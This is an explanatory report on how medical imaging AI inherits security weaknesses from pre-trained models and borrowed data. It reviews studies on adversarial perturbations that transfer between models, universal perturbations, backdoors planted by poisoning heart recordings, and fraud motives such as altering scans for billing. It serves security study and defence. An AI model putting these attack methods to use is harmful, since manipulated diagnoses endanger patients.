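# Security risks of transfer learning in health informatics: vulnerabilities inherited from pre-trained models and borrowed data

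## Why medical AI reuses models and data, and what it means to inherit a vulnerability

Transfer learning is the reuse of a model or data from one domain or task to improve learning on another. For example, a developer who wants software to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays usually takes a neural network that another team has trained, often on photographs with no medical content, and trains it further on clinical images. The original network is the source model, and the resulting clinical system is the adapted model. The domain that supplied the model or data, such as everyday photographs, is the auxiliary domain. Reuse requires fewer labels and less computing time, but the developer did not make the borrowed weights and examples and has little means of checking them, so faults in them can carry over into clinical use.

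Labels are the main bottleneck in medical AI. A classifier learns from examples already marked with the right answer, and marking scans or tissue slides usually takes a specialist, whose time is expensive. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) adds that medical datasets are often small and unbalanced, and that they vary with the scanner, protocol and hospital. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2020) describes the same shortage of labelled data across healthcare. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) puts the medical image datasets of its time at between several thousand and a couple of hundred thousand images. ImageNet, the public collection of everyday photographs on which image networks commonly learn first, has roughly one million.

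The usual explanation for why pre-trained weights help is that they are already closer to a good solution for the new task than random weights are. Rezaei and Liu (2019) give this explanation in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* and argue that the same closeness makes the adapted model easier to attack.

### A chest X-ray classifier that began with photographs

Raghu and colleagues, for example, started with ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with weights learned on ImageNet. They replaced its last layer, which scored 1,000 everyday categories, with one that scored five chest conditions: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. They then trained the whole network on CheXpert, a public set of about 223,000 chest X-rays.

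The adapted model has two parts, and it is convenient to write it as

f(x) = h(g(x)).

Here x is the X-ray. The encoder g turns it into a list of numbers, its features, and the head h turns the features into a prediction. For each condition k, the head computes a score p_k = σ(w_k · g(x) + b_k), where w_k and b_k are weights that the head learns and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The head is new, but the encoder starts as g₀, the encoder of the ImageNet network.

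If the encoder gives two images the same features, so that g(x) = g(x′), then h(g(x)) = h(g(x′)) for every possible head h. A hospital therefore cannot train a head to distinguish the two images. Anyone who can download the source model can study g₀ without access to the hospital's system.

How much of g₀ remains after training depends on the form of transfer learning. If the developer trains only the head, the encoder stays exactly as published. Fine-tuning means further training some or all of the source model's weights on new data; full fine-tuning lets every weight change, starting from g₀. Other methods keep the published weights fixed and train a small addition, such as a prompt (a set of learned numbers that enters the model with the input) or an adapter (a small module between existing layers). A developer can also borrow data instead of a model by mixing examples from another domain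 or institution into the training set. The encoder may then have started from random weights, and any outside influence comes through the examples. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, give the example of a factory that has too few sales records and learns from firms with similar products. A small hospital that adds a larger hospital's scans to its training set is doing much the same.

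Among the 705 studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, 219 (31.1%) used prompts, adapters or other methods that train few weights, 118 (16.7%) fine-tuned the full model, and 251 (35.6%) mixed methods or applied them in sequence. Their selection rules largely excluded studies that train only a head, so the 61 cases they counted can't be used to estimate how common that practice is. No method consistently performed best in controlled comparisons within the studies.

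### What the borrowed start gains

By 2019, starting from ImageNet weights had become nearly universal in medical imaging, and Raghu and colleagues tested how much it helped. They trained the same networks from ImageNet weights and from random weights, then compared the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. On about 250,000 retinal photographs, ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 96.7% with ImageNet weights and 96.4% with random weights. On chest X-rays, the difference was at most about one percentage point for each of the five conditions, with ImageNet weights better for some and random weights better for others.

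Pre-training helped more when datasets were small. With 5,000 retinal images, ResNet-50 scored 94.6% starting from ImageNet weights and 92.2% starting from random ones, though a network about a third of its size gained only 0.3 points. The gap had nearly closed by 50,000 images. Starting from ImageNet weights also shortened training, and part of that speedup remained when the experimenters kept only the scale of the weights and discarded the learned features. Later work did not settle how much ImageNet pre-training helps with medical images. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) reviews evidence that ImageNet features fit grey-scale medical images poorly.

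Raghu and colleagues provide evidence of how much of the source model remains after fine-tuning. They measured how similar two networks' internal features were, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. In the first layer, two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights scored 0.865 with each other, against 0.647 for two networks that began from different random weights. By the last block of layers, the scores were 0.313 and 0.276. Rezaei and Liu state that the encoder stays close to the public one even after full retraining, which these figures support for the early layers but barely for the late ones. Similar features make a shared weakness possible, but finding out whether one exists requires an attack.

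Since about 2023, the source model has increasingly been a foundation model, a large model pre-trained on broad data for reuse across many tasks. A medical foundation model is pre-trained on broad medical data. RETFound, the example in *General artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and treatment of cancer*, learned from unlabelled retinal images. Others learn from scans paired with existing radiology reports, and *From task-specific AI to multimodal foundation models in PET/CT* notes that such text can replace some hand-made labels. The term is used loosely, and in radiology it may refer to an image encoder, a joint representation of images and text, a generative model or a generalist system. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* recommends distinguishing between these because they need different validation.

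Research on adapting such models has grown quickly. Phuntsho and colleagues found no eligible studies from before 2023, 26 from 2023, 130 from 2024, 261 from 2025 and 288 from the first seven months of 2026. About half addressed classification or diagnosis, nearly as many addressed outlining organs and lesions, and tissue slides were the most common material. Clinical evidence has not kept pace, and only 173 of the 705 studies (24.5%) had confirmed validation on independent outside data. In pathology, perhaps the most developed field, the evidence is mainly retrospective, according to *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs*. A review cited in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that, as of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared only one product based on a foundation model, Aidoc's CARE1.

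### Adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors

Attacks on such systems differ in when the attacker intervenes. An adversarial example targets a finished model. It is an input that the attacker has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it, and the alteration, called a perturbation, can be too faint for a person to see. The attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's weights, and black-box if the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Black-box attackers often develop the attack on a surrogate, a substitute model they can inspect, and hope that the inputs that fool it will also fool the target.

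Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker manipulates training data to change what the model learns. The aim is either to worsen the model's general performance or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a particular input pattern called the trigger. Rezaei and Liu give the example of a face-recognition system whose training set includes pictures of John in a special hat. Once trained, the system identifies anyone wearing that hat as John. An attacker who controls the model can also plant a backdoor directly in its weights. Privacy attacks are a separate family that includes membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to determine whether a given person's record was in its training data.

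Two numbers describe a backdoor: clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on unmodified inputs, and attack success rate, which is the share of manipulated inputs that receive the output the attacker chose. A good backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, so ordinary testing will not reveal it. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) show this in *SoK*, a systematization of research on healthcare AI security, using a network that sorts single-lead heart recordings into four types. They poisoned 5% of the training recordings so that a trigger would produce a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. Clean accuracy fell from 85.08% to 83.05%, a drop that a hospital could easily attribute to chance, while the attack success rate was 97.67%. When they poisoned 1% of the recordings with the same trigger, the attack success rate was zero.

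### When a vulnerability counts as inherited

An adapted model can be open to any of these attacks for reasons that have nothing to do with where it came from. A working definition is therefore needed. A vulnerability of an adapted model is inherited if

1. it is traceable to the source model or to borrowed data;
2. it is present after adaptation;
3. it is absent or smaller with a different starting point.

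The last two conditions can be written as a comparison. Let A(s, D) be the model a developer gets by adapting the starting point s with clinical data D, and let V measure the weakness, for example as an attack success rate. Then V(A(s, D)) must be above zero, and it must exceed V(A(s′, D)) for some other starting point s′, with the same clinical data and training procedure. A weakness can be partly inherited and partly introduced during adaptation, and the difference between the two values is the inherited part. For borrowed data, s′ stands for the same training run without the borrowed examples.

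Traceability has to be a separate condition because changing the starting point also changes other things, such as accuracy. In Raghu and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50 trained on 5,000 images lost more than two points of AUC when it started from random weights. A less accurate model may be easier or harder to attack simply because it is less accurate, even if it inherited no vulnerability. The choice of s′ also matters. Two source models that both learned from ImageNet may have the same flaw, and swapping one for the other would then hide it.

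If two hospitals fine-tune the same public source model, each on its own X-rays, and one perturbation fools both systems because of what they share, the systems have inherited a vulnerability. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) raised this concern in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, observing that nearly all of the most successful medical vision systems were fine-tuned versions of a few ImageNet networks. But perturbations often carry over even between models that don't share a source, so fooling both systems does not prove that the vulnerability was inherited. Testing that would require rebuilding one of the systems from another starting point and checking whether the perturbation works less well. How much ImageNet pre-training contributes to the effect is a separate empirical question.

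Now suppose that the source model is sound and a contractor plants a backdoor while fine-tuning it for the hospital. This backdoor is not inherited, because it does not come from the source model and the contractor could have planted it starting from any other model. The heart-recording backdoor is not inherited either, because the attacker poisoned the target task's own training data. But if the hospital shares its compromised model and a second hospital adapts it further, the first hospital's model becomes the source model for the second, and any backdoor that survives the new training is inherited.

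A third possibility is a weakness that any network trained on the small clinical dataset would have. For example, nearly every collapsed lung in the dataset might have been imaged after treatment, with a chest drain in view, so every network would learn to look for the drain. Changing the source model would not help, so the third condition fails, and the hospital needs better data. If some source models led to markedly more reliance on the drain than others, only the extra reliance would count as inherited.

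Chang and colleagues used full knowledge of the model's weights to attack BiomedCLIP, a foundation model trained on 15 million biomedical images paired with text. One attack reduced accuracy to 5% on 100 test images that the model had originally classified correctly. The experiment found a weakness in a potential source model. It did not test whether a hospital's adapted version would still have that weakness or whether a different starting point would have been safer, so it leaves open whether the vulnerability would be inherited under this definition.

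### Who could tamper, and why

The source model differs from other targets because it is publicly available. Rezaei and Liu point out that an attacker can alter a well-known model and upload it as the original. Hallaji and colleagues add that sharing platforms often host several variants of the same network under weak rules, and that nobody can tell a harmful variant from a legitimate refinement by looking at the weights. A supplier of borrowed data has a similar opportunity, but would alter examples and labels instead of weights. The other actors below are based on Chang and colleagues' account of who might attack healthcare AI.

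| Possible attacker | What the attacker can reach | Possible aim |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a source model, or someone who uploads an altered copy | Weights, before the hospital adapts them | A backdoor in every system built on that copy |
| Company that trains or runs the model for the hospital | Training data, sometimes the model itself | Learning private facts about patients |
| Cybercriminal | Image archives and training data, through outdated hospital systems | Ransom, disruption, theft of records |
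| Clinician or other staff | Inputs at the point of care, and the model's answers | Billing for needless or fictitious treatment |
| Patient | Data that the patient supplies, for instance in telemedicine | Hiding a stigmatised condition, or moving up a surgical waiting list |
| Insurer or similar organisation | Little without a partner | Lower payments |

Only some of these people can use an adversarial example, because they must be able to change the input itself. Staff or an intruder in the image archive can alter an image file between the scanner and the model. Patients can usually alter only what they send in. The same limit applies to setting off a backdoor that somebody else planted, because the trigger must reach the tampered model's input, either deliberately or by accident.

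Finlayson and colleagues thought the money in American healthcare would give people a motive to manipulate medical AI. They cite annual spending of about $3.3 trillion in 2016 and an estimate of medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011, and they expected insurers to begin asking for an algorithm's confirmation before paying. In one of their hypothetical examples, a dermatologist who profits from unnecessary operations could perturb images of harmless moles until the insurer's model classifies them as needing surgery. Borderline cases would work best, because even a specialist could not say that the answer was wrong. A company running a cancer trial could alter scans so that tumours appear to shrink. An insurer obliged to cover eye surgery after a positive reading could alter mildly positive retinal images to pay for fewer operations. Similar fraud has already been committed by cruder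 means, and a Florida doctor received a 22-year sentence after more than three thousand unnecessary procedures.

Finlayson and colleagues explain why an attacker might alter a patient's image rather than substitute another patient's. Retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often nearly as individual as fingerprints, so a system could catch a substitution by checking each new image against earlier ones, whereas a perturbed image still belongs to the right patient. They suggested that scanners store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, which would make later changes to the file easier to confirm. This would not protect against a printed patch fixed to the lens, which they also considered.

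To show that the attacks were feasible, they fine-tuned ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, pneumothorax (air around the lung) on chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin images. Clean accuracy was 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%. White-box perturbations that human readers could not see reduced accuracy to 0% on all three tasks. In the black-box test, they created perturbations using an independently trained model with the same architecture, and accuracy fell to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%. These results suggest that the success of an attacker without access to the model varies considerably by task. Visible adversarial patches were also effective, while control patches cut from ordinary medical images left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%.

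Discussions of medical AI security often start with this study, but it does not show that vulnerabilities are inherited from pre-trained models. Every classifier started from ImageNet pre-training, so there was no other starting point for comparison. The black-box results may be partly due to the shared pre-training, the shared architecture, or the fact that the surrogate and target models had learned the same task.

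### Which risks researchers have studied

Chang and colleagues collected 101 articles on attacks and defences in healthcare AI from ten years of security and AI research, and compared them with 3,162 medical journal articles to see where hospitals and researchers use the technology. The security studies cover attack types and medical uses unevenly. Adversarial examples account for 43.8% of the studies, while attacks on availability, which aim to make a model useless or too slow to use, account for 8.2%. Image diagnosis is the subject of 41.1%, and disease risk prediction of 2%. They found no poisoning studies for the automated coding of clinical notes, for predicting the effect of a treatment, or for epidemiology, and they suspect the reason is a lack of suitable public training data. Nearly all the studies were done in the laboratory on public datasets, because hospitals' data are private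 and experiments on working systems raise ethical objections.

More recent surveys cover a wider range of risks. In *SoK*, Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) examine the privacy risks of healthcare language models during data preparation, fine-tuning and use. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) lists manipulated models and compromised data pipelines alongside the older concerns.

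Transfer learning itself has received less attention. In 2019 Rezaei and Liu identified three studies with strong attacks specific to it, all of which assumed that the attacker had full access to the source model and black-box access to the adapted one. Chang and colleagues sort their 101 articles by type of attack and clinical use but not by the model's starting point, so we can't tell from their percentages how many experiments varied it.

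## Adversarial examples that carry over from the source model

A source model can pass on a weakness even if nobody has tampered with it. In any ordinary neural network, some small changes to the input cause large changes in the features. A new model that reuses the encoder inherits much of this sensitivity, and an attacker can use the public copy to look for such changes.

### How two hospitals come to share a weakness

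No head can separate two images with the same features, so an attacker can alter one image until its features match those of an image from another class. *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning* (2022) describes an early attack that matched features at one layer of the source model so that the adapted model would put both images in the same class.

The match does not have to be exact. When a perturbation turns the image x into x′, its features move by Δ = g(x′) − g(x), and the score of a head with weights w changes by w · Δ before σ converts it to a probability. Every head on the same encoder receives the same Δ.

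In this invented example, an encoder gives each X-ray two features, z₁ and z₂. One patient's X-ray has features (2, 1), and a perturbation changes them to (0.5, 1.5). Three hospitals use this encoder unchanged, and each trains a head that reports a condition when its score is above zero.

| Hospital and condition | Score | Original image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, air around the lung | z₁ − z₂ | 1 (probability 0.73) | −1 (0.27) |
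| B, fluid around the lung | 1.5z₁ − 0.5z₂ − 1.5 | 1 (0.73) | −1.5 (0.18) |
| C, enlarged heart | z₂ − 0.5 | 0.5 (0.62) | 1 (0.73) |

Hospitals A and B both miss their conditions, although they trained different heads for different tasks. Hospital C still gets the right answer because its head uses only z₂, which the perturbation happened to raise. A shared encoder makes a shared failure likely but doesn't guarantee it.

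Fine-tuning can weaken the effect. If hospital A also retrains its encoder, the same perturbation might move the features only from (2, 1) to (1.7, 1.1). The score would be 0.6 and the probability 0.65, so the hospital would still detect the condition. According to Rezaei and Liu, such attacks depend mainly on the attacker knowing the source model and the adapted encoder remaining close to it.

The attacker may not need to know what the adapted model is for. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) attacked systems fine-tuned from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model that outlines objects in images, using only the public model and no information about the later task or its data. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) used only SAM's encoder and called its weaknesses a "single-point risk"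 for the many applications built on it. These experiments show that attacks can carry over from a source model to models adapted from it, but measuring how much of a clinical model's weakness is inherited requires comparing it with a model trained from a different starting point.

### Retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph nodes

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) compared networks trained from ImageNet weights with the same networks trained from random weights, a comparison missing from the study by Finlayson and colleagues. They attacked each kind using adversarial examples made on surrogates of both kinds.

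The networks had three tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy that needs referral in 88,702 retinal photographs, recognising 14 conditions in 112,120 chest X-rays, and finding metastatic breast cancer in 327,680 small tiles cut from lymph-node slides. Each task used two architectures, Inception-v3 and Densenet-121. The simulated attacker aimed to cause any wrong answer, and could neither see the target network's weights nor send it test inputs.

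Bortsova and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most 1% of the brightness range, the largest perturbation they tried that still looked subtle in all three types of image. They judged subtlety by inspecting a sample themselves and using a numerical measure of similarity, and acknowledged that a blinded study with medical experts would have been better.

They reported AUC on the perturbed images rather than an attack success rate, so lower values mean the attack transferred better. An AUC of 0.5 matches random guessing, and an AUC of 0 means the model ranks every diseased image below every healthy one. The results below are averages over two attack methods and both architectures, with the target and surrogate trained on the same data.

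| Architectures | Target's start | Surrogate's start | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | None | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | None | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
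| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

For retinal photographs, adversarial perturbations transferred much more effectively when the surrogate and target models were both pre-trained on ImageNet. Perturbations from an ImageNet surrogate reduced the AUC of an ImageNet target with the same architecture from 0.94 to 0.00, while a randomly initialised target still scored 0.63 against the same kind of surrogate. When the architectures differed, the ImageNet target scored 0.24 and the randomly initialised target 0.71. The gap was smaller for chest X-rays, where the two targets scored 0.31 and 0.63 with the same architecture and 0.50 and 0.65 with different ones.

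However, pre-training did not make the retinal networks easier to fool in general. When the surrogate shared the targets' architecture but had started from random weights, the ImageNet-initialized target scored 0.80 and the randomly initialized target scored 0.44. The pre-trained network was weak against attackers whose surrogates had also started from ImageNet weights, which is a realistic threat because many developers and attackers use those weights.

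In the lymph-node results, by contrast, adversarial examples transferred less well between two pre-trained networks than between two randomly initialized ones. The two kinds of target scored almost the same (0.61 and 0.60) against an ImageNet surrogate with the same architecture. The lymph-node networks showed no sign of an inherited vulnerability in this test.

Bortsova and colleagues suggest two ways pre-training could make networks fail on the same inputs. Networks with the same architecture start from identical weights, and all the pre-trained networks may retain features learned from ImageNet. Identical weights can't be the whole explanation, because the effect appeared between different architectures. Retained features would also fit the pattern across tasks, since ImageNet weights raised AUC on clean images by eight points for retinas, three for X-rays and none for lymph nodes, although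 three tasks are too few to establish a rule.

The experimenters shuffled the same pixel changes into random positions to check that the perturbations were not simply damaging the images. At the perturbation size used in the table, the shuffled changes left AUC within about one point of its original value.

An outside attacker will often lack the hospital's training data. To measure how much this matters, Bortsova and colleagues split each dataset into two halves with no patients in common. For randomly initialised networks with the same architecture, training the surrogate on the other half instead of the target's half weakened the attack, raising the target's AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56 for retinas, from 0.48 to 0.56 for X-rays and from 0.41 to 0.67 for lymph nodes. Halving the surrogate's data raised the retinal figure further, to 0.75, but changed the other two by only 0.02 or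 0.03. When the surrogate's architecture also differed from the target's, changing the data mattered much less for X-rays and lymph nodes.

Private data protected small pre-trained models less well. In another experiment, the targets learned from a tenth of one half of the data (about 3,900 retinal photographs, 4,000 X-rays or 14,900 lymph-node tiles), while the surrogates learned from the entire other half. This setup is closer to that of a hospital that has a small private dataset and starts from a public model.

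| Task | Start of both networks | No attack | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Retina | Random | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-ray | ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Chest X-ray | Random | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Lymph node | ImageNet | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Lymph node | Random | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The chest X-ray result is easier to interpret than the large difference in the retinal comparison, where the random network was not much better than guessing before the attack and had little accuracy to lose. In the chest X-ray comparison, the two networks had the same architecture and started with more similar scores. The attack cut the pre-trained network's AUC by 11 points and the random network's by 1, leaving the random network with the higher score.

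Bortsova and colleagues advised developers of systems that someone might want to manipulate to keep the architecture, starting weights and details of the training data out of public documents, but still publish how they evaluated the system. They also suggested custom architectures and random initialisation, but only alongside other defences and only if performance did not drop much. For a hospital with few images, it could drop a great deal. In the small retinal experiment, training without ImageNet weights lowered AUC on clean images by 27 points.

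### Universal perturbations made from everyday photographs

The perturbations in those experiments were computed separately for each image. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that changes a model's answer on most images it is added to. It is more practical for an attacker, who can prepare it once and add it to patient images they have never seen.

Computing such a pattern normally requires images like those the model learned from, which attackers may not have if medical images are kept private. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, tested whether everyday photographs would work instead. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks to sort skin lesions into seven classes, cross-sectional retinal scans into four, and chest X-rays into pneumonia or normal. They then computed universal perturbations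 for each network from 100,000 photographs with no medical content.

Their main measure was the fooling rate, the share of test images whose predicted label changed when they added the perturbation, whether or not the original label was correct. They gave the perturbation's mathematical norm, a measure of its size, as a percentage of the average image's norm. The table shows the results for Inception-v3 with perturbations from ImageNet photographs; the range for retinal scans also covers a second photograph collection, Open Images.

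| Task | Start | Clean accuracy | Perturbation size | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | ImageNet | 87.7% | 4% | about 80% |
| Skin lesions | Random | 79.2% | 8% | 50.0% |
| Retinal scans | ImageNet | 95.5% | 8% | 40–60% |
| Retinal scans | Random | 95.3% | 16% | 75.3% |
| Chest X-rays | ImageNet | 97.6% | 4% | about 50% |
| Chest X-rays | Random | 97.8% | 8% | 22.2% |

The comparison is uneven because the random networks faced perturbations twice as large. They still had lower fooling rates for skin lesions and chest X-rays, which is fairly strong evidence that pre-training made the attack easier. The evidence is strongest for X-rays, where both networks were equally accurate on clean images. For retinal scans, the random network's higher fooling rate could come entirely from the larger perturbation, so the experiment can't show whether pre-training made the attack easier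 or harder.

Networks trained from random initialisation were still vulnerable. Perturbations made from photographs fooled them far more often than random noise of the same size, which fooled them on 7.3% of skin images, 9.9% of retinal scans and 0.4% of X-rays. Some of this vulnerability therefore does not come from pre-training.

Perturbations from Open Images photographs gave broadly similar results, but architecture made more difference. For skin lesions, the fooling rate at a perturbation size of 4% was about 70% for ResNet50 and between 30% and 50% for VGG16, an older network. For retinal scans at a size of 8%, both networks had rates of 60–70%, slightly higher than Inception-v3's.

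The fooling rate on chest X-rays stopped at about 50% for all three architectures because the perturbation made the networks label most X-rays as normal. About half of the test images were already normal, and an image counts as fooled only if its label changes. Only the pneumonia half could change from pneumonia to normal, so 50% is close to the maximum. In a hospital, networks fooled this way would miss most cases of pneumonia.

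Minagi and colleagues trace the direction of the error to the everyday photographs. The procedure searched for the pattern that would change the most labels on them. The X-ray networks classified about 80% of these photographs as pneumonia, so the easiest way to change labels was to push them from pneumonia to normal. Perturbations computed from real X-rays were not limited to that direction and made the network misclassify almost everything.

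The experimenters also computed targeted perturbations, which aim to make the model predict a particular class. Most succeeded on more than 90% of test images, but these success rates include images that would have received the target label anyway. Harmless moles made up so much of the skin dataset that even random noise scored between 64% and 73% when they were the target class.

Some targeted attacks failed or had limited success. On VGG16, perturbations meant to produce a melanoma diagnosis succeeded on only about 10% of images, little better than random noise. The paper's text attributes this failure to ResNet50, but its results table shows that ResNet50 classified about 95% of the images as melanoma. Attacks on ResNet50 were weaker on retinal scans, where those targeting abnormal blood-vessel growth under the retina had a success rate of 35.5% with ImageNet photographs and 48.3% with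 Open Images, compared with 26.1% for random noise. Attacks meant to make X-rays look like pneumonia had success rates of 60–80% across the three architectures, probably because most of the photographs already had that label and the procedure had little left to change.

The attack requires the weights of the adapted clinical model. Minagi and colleagues did not compute a perturbation on the public ImageNet network and carry it over to a hospital's system. They showed that keeping medical images secret offers little protection if the adapted model leaks or is published. They consider such exposure plausible because developers release some medical models openly and hospitals may exchange models to avoid exchanging patient data.

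### When pre-training harms robustness and when it helps

Research outside medicine seems to disagree about whether pre-training makes a network easier or harder to attack. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reported large gains in robustness, while *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite. The two papers studied different kinds of training.

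Zhang and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch with networks fine-tuned from ordinary ImageNet weights on seven sets of images, including pets, cars, food and computer-generated letters. The attacker knew each network's weights. On CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, both kinds of ResNet-18 scored about 95% on clean images. Under attack, the network trained from scratch scored 57.3% and the fine-tuned one 1.3%. Training only a new head on the pre-trained network gave 78.5% on clean images and zero under attack.

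Two further tests connect this weakness to the source model. A universal perturbation computed on the ImageNet network alone clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but barely affected those trained from scratch. On the letters, a perturbation that fooled the fully fine-tuned network also fooled it at the very start of fine-tuning, before it could have learned much from the new images. These tests and the comparison on CIFAR-10 together meet all three conditions for an inherited vulnerability, although none of the data is medical.

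Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that networks learn two kinds of useful pattern. Robust features, such as the shape of a letter, survive small changes to the image. Non-robust features look like noise to a person but still help the network predict the label, and small changes can alter them. ImageNet is a hard task for a network of limited size, so the network relies heavily on non-robust features, and fine-tuning leaves these largely in place. Consistent with this account, the average share of clean accuracy lost under attack fell from about 81% for the smallest of five networks to 69% for the largest.

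Their claim that fine-tuned networks did worse under every attack they tried is slightly too strong. In their results, the fine-tuned network did better twice, on flowers under one of the stronger attacks and on food under a larger single-step perturbation. Under the largest perturbations, both kinds of network often scored close to zero, so a network trained from scratch may be more robust than a fine-tuned one and still be easy to defeat.

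Hendrycks and colleagues obtained their gains with adversarial training, in which the developer creates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. They used it first on small versions of ImageNet images and then on the target data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% with adversarial training from scratch to 57.4% with adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, it rose from 24.3% to 33.5%. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed in either case. They stated that pre-training without adversarial examples gave no substantial robustness to attack, so their results do not contradict those of Zhang and colleagues.

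Zhang and colleagues tested the combinations on CIFAR-10 as well.

| Training of the source model | Training on the target data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random start) | Ordinary | 95.4% | 57.3% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 95.8% | 66.1% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 80.7% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 90.9% | 86.9% |

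Pre-training reduced robustness when neither pre-training nor fine-tuning included adversarial examples. When the source model had learned to resist them, much of that resistance survived ordinary fine-tuning, so a developer can inherit robustness as well as weakness. The percentages can't be compared directly with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, who evidently used a stronger attack, since a network with ordinary training from scratch scored zero against it.

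When some of the training labels in the 2019 experiments were wrong, networks that started from ordinary ImageNet pre-training made far fewer errors than those trained from scratch. This tolerance of mislabelled data is also called "robustness", but it doesn't protect a network against someone who alters its inputs.

The second row of the table applies to a hospital that fine-tunes an ordinary ImageNet network in the ordinary way. It is unclear how closely medical results would match that row. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks were generally more vulnerable when the new images differed more from ImageNet, which suggests greater risk for networks trained on X-rays and tissue slides. But in Bortsova and colleagues' main experiment, the lymph-node networks showed no extra vulnerability to attacks made with ImageNet surrogates. The two findings can both be correct, because Zhang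 and colleagues attacked each network with full knowledge of its weights, whereas Bortsova and colleagues tested whether an attack on one network carries over to another.

For the same reason, adversarial pre-training may help less against attacks that use surrogate models. Bortsova and colleagues pointed out that it could make each network harder to attack directly but also make networks from the same source more alike, which would help perturbations transfer, and they left the question open.

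More recent work has concentrated on adversarial fine-tuning, in which developers use adversarial examples during fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pre-trained architectures on six datasets in 1,440 training configurations. Convolutional networks (the older family that includes ResNet) with supervised pre-training on large datasets often did best, even though developers increasingly favour newer architectures and source models trained for robustness. A robust source model is therefore not always the best starting point for adversarial fine-tuning. This report discusses the medical value of adversarial fine-tuning, and how much it reduces accuracy, with the other methods of repair.

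### Pathology and radiology foundation models

The medical experiments with ImageNet networks are now several years old, and developers increasingly start from foundation models trained on medical images. This removes the mismatch between photographs and scans, but many hospitals may still share one encoder. In pathology, developers often leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small head, as in the example with three hospitals.

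Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested seven such encoders. For each one, they trained a linear head to sort tiles from colorectal tissue slides into nine classes. They then computed, without using the head, a universal perturbation that pushed the features of an altered tile as far as possible from those of the original. One perturbation computed on the encoder UNI2-h reduced the accuracy of that encoder's classifier to 12.27%, close to random guessing among nine classes.

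The same pattern also reduced the accuracy of classifiers built on encoders that were not used to compute it, from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same size had a negligible effect. On tiles from a separate collection covering six tumour types, accuracy dropped by about 20% across the models.

Because the encoders stayed frozen and the attack ignored the heads, the weakness came from the source models. Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath were almost equally accurate on clean tiles, but a hospital using Virchow2 would have lost about 24 points more to this pattern than one using Prov-GigaPath. Switching encoders would not remove the weakness entirely, because all seven shared part of it. Wang and colleagues think that independently trained models have learned similar ways of representing tissue. The shared architecture may also be responsible,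 since all seven encoders were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. The study included no network trained from scratch that could separate these explanations.

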